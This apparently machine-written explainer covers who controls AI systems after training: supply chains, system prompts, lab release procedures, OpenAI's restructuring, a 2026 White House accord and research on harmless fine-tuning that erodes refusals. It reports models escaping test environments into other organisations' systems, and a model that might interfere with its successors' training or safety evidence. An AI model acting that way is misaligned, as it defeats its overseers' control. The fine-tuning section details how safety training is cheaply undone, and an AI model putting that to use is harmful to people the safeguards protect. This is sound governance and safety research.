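# Who controls an AI system after it has been built: release, modification and deployment

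## What is left to control once an AI system has been built?

An AI system keeps changing after its developer, the organisation that trains and first tests the model, has built it. Other companies adapt the model, connect it to their own software and data, and sell the result. The developer releases new versions, retires old ones and revises its rules for customers. Control after building is the power to decide who may alter the system, who may use it and for what, who can see what it is doing, and who can switch it off.

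Researchers began to treat this as a subject of its own in 2022 and 2023. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) started from the debate over whether AI labs should post their models online or keep them secret. He observed that a model is both information, in the form of a file people can copy, and a tool they can use remotely without having the file. A developer that keeps the file and offers only remote use retains some control over how people use the model. Shevlane called this structured access. His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI let approved customers use over the internet.

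Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace to Nissenbaum (1996) the worry that so many people contribute to a computer system that nobody can be held accountable for it. They point out that the contributors are now often separate companies, each controlling its own component and passing data to the next. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 model providers, searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations with some link to the AI business, or 4,520 after they dropped names that rarely recur. Both counts leave out links made through private deals.

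### A hospital's patient assistant

Suppose a hospital's website has an assistant that patients can ask when to stop eating before an operation, or how to move an appointment. The hospital bought the assistant from a software firm, which built it on a general-purpose language model that an AI company had trained. The model runs in the data centres of a third company, which rents out computing power.

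That makes five parties. The AI company is the developer and the computing company is the cloud host. The software firm is a downstream developer, someone who modifies a model that another organisation trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts both retraining a model and building software around it as modification. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The patients are the users.

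The example is invented but plausible. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) sketches a British company that sells hospitals a tool for spotting cancer in lung X-rays. The tool includes another supplier's voice-recognition model, which transcribes the doctors' comments. One organisation can also fill several roles. OpenAI, as Cen and colleagues note, is a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of its own chatbot. A hospital with good engineers could do the software firm's job itself.

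A company in the chain may understand little about firms even one or two steps away, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". The AI company may not know that its model is talking to surgical patients. Some risks also belong to no single party. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes risks that arise from the interaction of components and appear only in use. For example, the developer might train the model to add a caution to medical answers, while the software firm, wanting a tidy chat window, tells it to keep every answer under forty words. Neither decision looks dangerous alone, but together they lead the model to leave out the caution.

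### The parts of the assistant

The main thing left to control is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, also works by changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes them again by training the finished model on new data. The software firm might fine-tune the model on a few thousand of the hospital's past replies to patients so that the assistant learns local names and procedures. This can also undo some of the safety training, even when nobody intends it to.

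The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the patient's message. The firm might use it to instruct the model to discuss only this hospital's services, never suggest a dose, and send anyone with chest pain to the emergency line. Shevlane gives an early example from GPT-3. A developer could turn the general model into a mathematics helper by placing a few sample questions and answers before the user's own question. One sample was a question about a presidential candidate followed by a polite refusal, included in the hope that the model would follow the pattern. Anyone able to edit those few lines of text could remove the restriction.

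The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and steps to follow. In the hospital, it fetches leaflets and connects to the appointment system. The model can produce a request to cancel an operation, but whether the operation is cancelled depends on the permissions the firm has built in and on whether a nurse has to approve the change first. Buytaert (2026) argues in *Responsibility follows control* that the people who configure software agents in general decide what the model's output can do.

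Safeguards are protections outside the weights, such as filters that scan messages, monitoring of traffic, and checks on who opens an account. The developer, the host, the software firm, or all three may run them.

### What a safety test covers

A configuration is one exact combination of weights, system prompt, scaffold, safeguards and serving software. Because a safety test is run on a configuration, its result applies to other products that use the same model only as far as they resemble the tested one, and a shared brand name is poor evidence of that similarity.

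In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in what it called "two configurations", Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards for high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic explained at the launch that when Fable 5 users ask about certain topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Somebody who probes Fable 5 with hacking questions is therefore largely testing a filter and the older model. The results would be a bad guide to Mythos 5, even though it has the same weights as Fable 5.

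The system prompt also affects how safely a model responds. In tests of a later version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, because the system prompt there contains safety instructions. A hospital assistant built on such a model would instead have whatever system prompt the software firm wrote.

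Changes made after training can affect what a model is able to do as well as how it behaves. Williams and colleagues report a survey by Davidson and others of techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or having it choose among several attempts at an answer. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Even if a developer's tests show that the bare model cannot do something dangerous, the same model may be able to do it with a good scaffold.

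The developer's tests are still useful to the hospital because they provide evidence about the assistant's underlying weights, and the hospital could hardly produce that evidence itself. But somebody has to test the assistant again in the form patients will use, with its own prompt and its link to the appointment system.

### The decisions that remain

Once a model exists, six kinds of decision about it stay open.

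- Changing the weights, whether by fine-tuning on hospital letters or by retraining to fix a fault.
- Changing the surrounding software. This takes in the system prompt, the scaffold, the filters and the programs that serve the model, and most day-to-day changes fall here.
- Setting permitted uses. The developer usually does this through a usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may do with the model. The hospital may add stricter rules of its own.
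- Admitting or removing users. The term covers business customers with accounts at the developer or the host, and also the patients who log in.
- Seeing how the model is used: who holds the record of questions and answers, and who may read it.
- Replacing the model with another version, or withdrawing it altogether.

These decisions depend on one another. Shevlane separates use controls, which govern who may do what with a system, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from getting around the use controls. Banning a use achieves little if a customer can retrain the model to permit it. Withdrawing a model likewise depends on knowing who has it. Brown reports a proposal by Stanford researchers that developers should notify everyone downstream when they update or retire a model, but concedes that this is difficult when people have downloaded a copy without telling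 anyone.

### Three arrangements

Who holds the six decisions depends mostly on where the weights are.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on its own servers and customers send it requests. The developer can then enforce its rules because every request goes through those servers. Shevlane describes how OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, and those it judged case by case. A developer can also watch for violations, cut off offenders, cap the number of requests and change the rules later. It can let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights, and vet each change they propose. But the software firm still writes the system prompt and the scaffold, and the hospital still decides which patients get in.

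It is less clear who controls a model when it runs in an environment the developer cannot enter. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a service called Bedrock that lets customers rent models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only its own Bedrock team operates. The developer has no access to these accounts, so it cannot see logs, prompts or answers.

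A developer can still set conditions before it hands over the copy, and the conditions for Anthropic's strongest models changed within months. In June 2026, under AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS share prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which could store them for up to 30 days. Under the revised version in place by October, AWS stores the material for up to 30 days, its own staff may review it, and Anthropic receives none of it. Anthropic requires this review, but AWS carries it out, and a customer who has not agreed to it gets an error message unless they have an exemption. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can also suspend the access of a customer who breaks the rules.

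Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company's policies for these models "follow the model" onto every cloud that offers them. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a further split of control, designed for customers with strict confidentiality duties, such as hospitals. The customer can store the record of use in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, Anthropic's automated systems search that record for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's staff investigate whatever the search finds.

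A developer can also deliver a copy to run on the customer's own machines. The developer can lock the copy with a licence key that may expire, but Shevlane expects such locks to be less secure than control through the cloud. The developer also cannot directly see what the customer does with the copy.

Open weights are weights published for anyone to download. Buytaert, who created the open-source publishing software Drupal and favours open weights, writes that they "unbundle control". The developer decides how to train, test and document the model and whether to release it. A repository such as Hugging Face decides what to display about the model's origin and which files to check. The product builder decides nearly everything else. After release, the developer cannot recall every copy or monitor how people use them. It can attach a licence, though Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation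 Model Deployment* (2023) warns that typically only the rightsholder, or someone acting for it, can enforce one.

In exchange, a customer that runs open weights on its own servers, such as a hospital, does not have to worry that a supplier will change the model overnight. Williams and colleagues add that a firm with the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through a developer's interface.

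| Decision | Developer hosts the model | Cloud or customer environment closed to the developer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | Developer; customers only through tools it offers | Developer supplies new versions; host or customer may fine-tune where terms and tools allow | Anyone with a copy |
| Changing the surrounding software | Developer for its own filters and servers; software firm for prompt and scaffold | Host or customer for the servers, partly on the developer's terms; software firm for prompt and scaffold | Whoever runs or builds on the copy |
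| Setting permitted uses | Developer, which can also enforce its rules; deployer may add stricter ones | Developer and host by contract; host or customer enforces | Developer by licence; in practice, whoever runs the copy |
| Admitting or removing users | Developer for business accounts; deployer for patients | Host for business accounts, sometimes on the developer's conditions; deployer for patients | Whoever runs the copy |
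| Seeing how the model is used | Developer, within its privacy terms; deployer for its own records | Host or customer; developer only as far as they agree | Whoever runs the copy |
| Replacing or withdrawing the model | Developer, for all customers at once; deployer can stop using it | Developer can end supply under its contract; host or customer has to act | Each holder, for its own copy only |

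A party with the power to make a decision may not use it well. Cobbe and colleagues looked at commercial AI services in 2023 and found that providers typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. Brown notes that a deployer may lack the specialist staff to watch for risks or correct errors in the underlying model. If the hospital's assistant began giving wrong advice about doses, the developer could have the messages on its servers without knowing that they came from patients. The hospital would know the patients but be unable to repair the model.

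## Who can release a model, and who can stop the release?

The developer has to decide that outsiders may use the model before the software firm or the hospital can decide anything about it. It makes that decision mostly under its own rules, usually called a safety framework or policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published such rules.

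These documents deal with catastrophes, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. They don't cover wrong advice to a surgical patient, so a model can pass its release review and still be a poor choice for a hospital.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weak points, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for training or release can go ahead. They don't have to tell the board of directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, until they have decided.

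The board and the Trust get a veto in one situation. Both must approve the report if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that the model, though dangerous in absolute terms, adds little to the danger because competitors already offer something similar.

The officer has broad discretion. The same person approves releases, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, checks major contracts against it and proposes changes to it. Staff who suspect a breach can report it to an executive who does not report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. About once a year an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

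Outside experts must review the Risk Report itself only if it covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, and by then the two executives have normally made their decision.

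OpenAI separates advice on releasing a model from the decision to release it. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews both reports and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the outcome. The framework did not name the group's members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* points out, so outsiders can't easily judge how independent the advice is.

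Parts of this arrangement have since changed. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said that month it was preparing a new version of the framework.

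According to Google (2026), an internal body called the Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind. Google also reviews applications built on its models, even if the underlying model has already passed. The rules on severe risks are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of protocols for detecting when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tighter security rules in the April 2026 version but calls its new governance section "thin". Its main complaint is that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. The same complaint applies to the ordinary procedure at the other two companies.

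### Changed models and models for internal use

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it publicly offers at the time. Between reports, a new or changed model needs its own published analysis only if Anthropic decides that it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

The 2024 version of the policy had a more mechanical rule for when Anthropic had to make a comprehensive assessment: after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. Under the present wording, an update that made a model less cautious but no more capable would not need a separate analysis. Readers might learn of such an update from the system card, the document on a model's tests that Anthropic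 publishes at release, or from the next Risk Report, which has to describe noteworthy changes in the company's protections.

A model can also do damage before outsiders can use it. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own. Anthropic's policy also describes a slower danger, in which a model that the company's staff use heavily might have the chance to interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

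Google DeepMind added a check for internal use in September 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), once a model crosses certain capability levels, staff must present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable, both before a large internal rollout and before an outside release. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

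Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment. The public may not hear about a model until after it is deployed internally. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can be in use during that time.

### OpenAI's safety committee and the two attorneys general

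An agreement with two American states gives OpenAI's board committee more power than the word "oversees" in the company's framework suggests. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a business under its control. In October 2025 it finished turning that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but also a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object in exchange for concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had urged them to block the plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

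These conditions bear most directly on releases:

- The nonprofit keeps control of the corporation, including the right to appoint and remove its directors.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It may oversee and review OpenAI's development of technology, and it can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware attorney general's statement.
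- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders, or any other interest. The signed agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) puts this rule in the corporation's founding certificate.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists a duty to give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

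A rule in a founding certificate is harder to change than a company policy. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Its board has to approve each change, but nobody outside the company does.

Critics have doubts about the people who would use the power to halt deployments. When the restructuring took effect, the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, welcomed the power. But he argued that the overlap seriously weakens the nonprofit's right to hire and fire the corporation's directors, because they would be supervising themselves. Another former employee,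 Todor Markov, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

The rule that only the mission counts also leaves directors more discretion than it seems to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". A director who believes that people benefit from getting new models quickly can vote for a release for that reason, without mentioning shareholders. The rule excludes arguments about shareholders' interests, but it does not set a level of risk at which the committee must say no.

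### The Bing test in India

A reviewing body can also fail because somebody else already has the model. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and cloud host at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. According to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before OpenAI had released it, without the users' knowledge, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The investigation was based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, and is summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

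Years earlier, Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* had described evidence, first noticed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that Microsoft was testing an AI version of Bing in India in late 2022 and that it was already behaving badly. This evidence makes the test more plausible, but it does not show which model Microsoft used or whether the board had cleared it.

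Windows Central repeated the claim about India in a report on the events that led OpenAI's board to briefly remove chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, and added that Altman had not shared the information. It also reported that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected at least some of the allegations.

The joint board could refuse approval, but if the account is right, Microsoft could skip the review because it owned the servers and did not need OpenAI to run the model. A few teams inside Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Lokmat Times.

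The committee that the attorneys general strengthened in 2025 has the same limit. It can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but its power over a partner that already has a copy depends on the contract with that partner. This is why it matters that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a duty to check major deployment contracts before the partner has a model to run.

### The White House Accord

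On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other developers' models in their clouds, are not among the six.

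The accord is two pages long. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses the controls.
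4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the fixes happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not law, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

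The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It should also "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

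The auditors arrive a month before the standards have to exist, which is a little odd. The standards are also internal, so auditors at different companies may be checking against different standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord's four layers don't require a release to wait for the audit or give anyone in the government the power to block a model. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board committee, and the company decides what to do about the launch. Still, a company that now chooses when to invite outside reviewers will always have one available, if it keeps its word. That would be a real change at Anthropic, whose policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow cases.

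### Commercial pressure

All these bodies depend on companies that earn money by releasing models, and sceptics expect the bodies to give way when a launch matters enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls commercial competition that drives a race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks competition for staff and reputation can push companies the other way.

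Some of the sceptics' evidence concerns the time allowed for testing. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given its safety testers only a few days to check new models, much less than before. Storyboard18, which relayed the story, said the o3 model was due within a week. The sources were anonymous, and a short test is not always a bad one. But a committee has less evidence to act on when testers have had only a few days, whatever its formal powers.

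A developer can also fall short of its own promises in smaller ways. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the first year of its policy. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it published them itself, which counts in its favour. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the old schedule forced its teams to rush. The change may well be sensible, but it also shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by allowing itself more time.

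Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 is a better test of the objection, because there competition changed the rule itself. Under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The current policy promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research:

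- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

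This leaves out the case that worries sceptics most, where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, because holding back may prevent little harm if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month anyway. But every developer in a close race can say the same, and each has to judge its rivals' safety from outside. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

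Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models or training for the sake of safety. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek describes this as a sign of the growing cost of keeping such models contained.

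OpenAI's pause applied only to training, and Anthropic's covers only general release, so it still allows internal use and limited releases to partners. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development itself neither feasible nor desirable. He announced Anthropic's pause himself, and he is one of the two people who must approve a release under the company's policy. The episode is good evidence that a chief executive can choose to wait, but it provides little evidence of whether a board, a trust or an advisory group could make an unwilling one wait. Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who should at least be able to tell when executives overrule a warning.

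Sometimes a company that hosts another developer's model limits its release. In August 2025 Microsoft offered xAI's model Grok 4 on its Azure cloud only as a limited preview because of safety concerns. Harikrishnan (2025), in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model*, contrasts this with how quickly Microsoft had added new models earlier that year. A host has its own customers and reputation to protect, and it loses less than the developer does if one model among many arrives late. But Microsoft's limit applied only to Azure, so xAI could still offer Grok 4 through its own service.

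## How does further training weaken a model's safety behaviour?

A company that fine-tunes a released model usually has harmless aims, like the software firm that trains the hospital's assistant on old replies to patients. The training may still make the model more willing to help with a crime, even though nothing in those replies encourages it to.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights on its own servers and let customers fine-tune the model through an interface, while Meta had published Llama's weights. The researchers trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of instructions about images.

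Each model received 330 harmful instructions before and after further training, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The rates below are the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
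| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after further training, so the prompt cannot explain the rise. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage, but repeating the data more often did not reliably increase the damage. Both models' safety behaviour became less reliable on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects.

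The GPT-3.5 result shows that fine-tuning by customers can weaken a model's safety training even when the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone who sets out to remove the safety training can do so more thoroughly and at little cost.

### Newer models

Those two models are now several generations old, but the effect has persisted. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion weights each, to produce 138 versions. Each run used 1,600 harmless examples, and most used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. The researchers then counted how many of 288 harmful requests each version complied with.

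The kind of data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca raised compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs, and a collection of programming instructions did so in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although maths raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

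Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on the instruction collections. When all its weights were trained on the same collections instead, it complied with 54% to 84%. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up 26 percentage points apart, so a firm that has tested one fine-tuned version can't assume that another model trained the same way on the same data will behave the same.

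Further training on as few as 100 examples can make a model much less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained all the weights of two models on 100 Alpaca examples, repeated five times. The share of unsafe answers to the harmful instructions compiled by Qi and colleagues rose from 6% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. LoRA training on 100 examples did not cause a comparable rise, but after LoRA training on 5,000 examples, Llama gave unsafe answers to 45% of the instructions.

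The evidence on medical data conflicts. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after LoRA training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training of the same model on the same dataset substantially weakened them. Different training settings could explain the difference. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a defence, and ordinary training is the baseline it has to beat.

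*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer, but three others (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three much smaller models to healthcare, law and finance and gave them 200 harmful requests. One of the three, TinyLlama, had refused nothing to begin with. These are the shares of requests that the other two failed to refuse:

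| Model | Before | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

These rises are small next to those from Alpaca. A hospital may care more that Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 0.53 to 0.46 after the healthcare training.

The milder results also come largely from exam questions and other tasks with short, fixed answers. A hospital's old letters are more like Alpaca because they are free-form replies to people's requests. These measurements don't cover the largest commercial models, which may have had more extensive safety training.

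### The first words of an answer

One explanation is that safety training can produce a high refusal rate by changing little more than the opening words of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on what it has already written, so an answer that begins "I can't help with that" rarely continues with instructions for a robbery. Qi and others, in a later paper that Paramkusham cites, call such safety training "shallow". Further training on instruction collections such as Alpaca then teaches the model to start answering straight away, which removes the refusal.

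Guo and colleagues tested the idea by making damaged models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. They used two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had received extra training in refusal before the harmless fine-tuning. Unsafe answers fell from 60% to 2% in the version with about 10,000 extra examples, and from 86% to 35% in the version with only 256. The opening words clearly matter a great deal, but a model can still apologise and then give an unsafe answer.

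The same researchers also copied internal states from the safe model into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer is the last major calculation before the model picks its first word, so copying its result is close to copying the choice.

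### Forgetting

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, since neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. If forgetting fully explained the weaker safety behaviour, a fine-tuned model would no longer internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Cao and colleagues checked this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal states to sort requests into harmful and harmless. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had in the original models. This held for all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests.

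The difference appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer began. At that point, the probes kept a median of 38% of their original separation in the versions that had become more compliant, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused. Versions whose compliance had risen more also lost more separation.

So the model still has the information that a request is harmful, but that information has less effect on how the answer starts. This fits the first-words explanation much better than forgetting. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. With requests from unfamiliar collections, the more compliant versions also lost some of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request.

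Heavier training may well also cause real forgetting. After Guo and colleagues retrained all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 28%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

The effects of milder training are harder to explain as general damage to the model. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples. In one run, the share of its Korean answers that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe rose by 14 percentage points. When they instead changed the weights at random by the same amount, they detected no rise. The effect evidently depends on the direction in which training moves the weights as well as the distance.

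### The geometry of the training path

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of how harmless training could move a model's weights in a harmful direction. It treats the model as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, and fine-tuning as moving that point. Earlier research suggests that only a few directions in this space matter much for safety. If 100 directions out of a billion matter, a random step has on average only a ten-millionth of its squared length in them, so harmless training ought to move the model very little in those directions.

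To define the sensitive directions, Springer and colleagues take a set of requests paired with ideal answers. They measure safety by the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to those answers. The safety loss, Δu, is the drop in this average when the weights move from their starting point θ* by an amount Δθ. For small moves,

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of the model's answers. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue measures the model's sensitivity in that direction. A step of length s along a direction with eigenvalue λ changes the answer probabilities by about ½λs², measured as KL divergence. The sensitive subspace, M, consists of the d directions with the largest eigenvalues and all their linear combinations.

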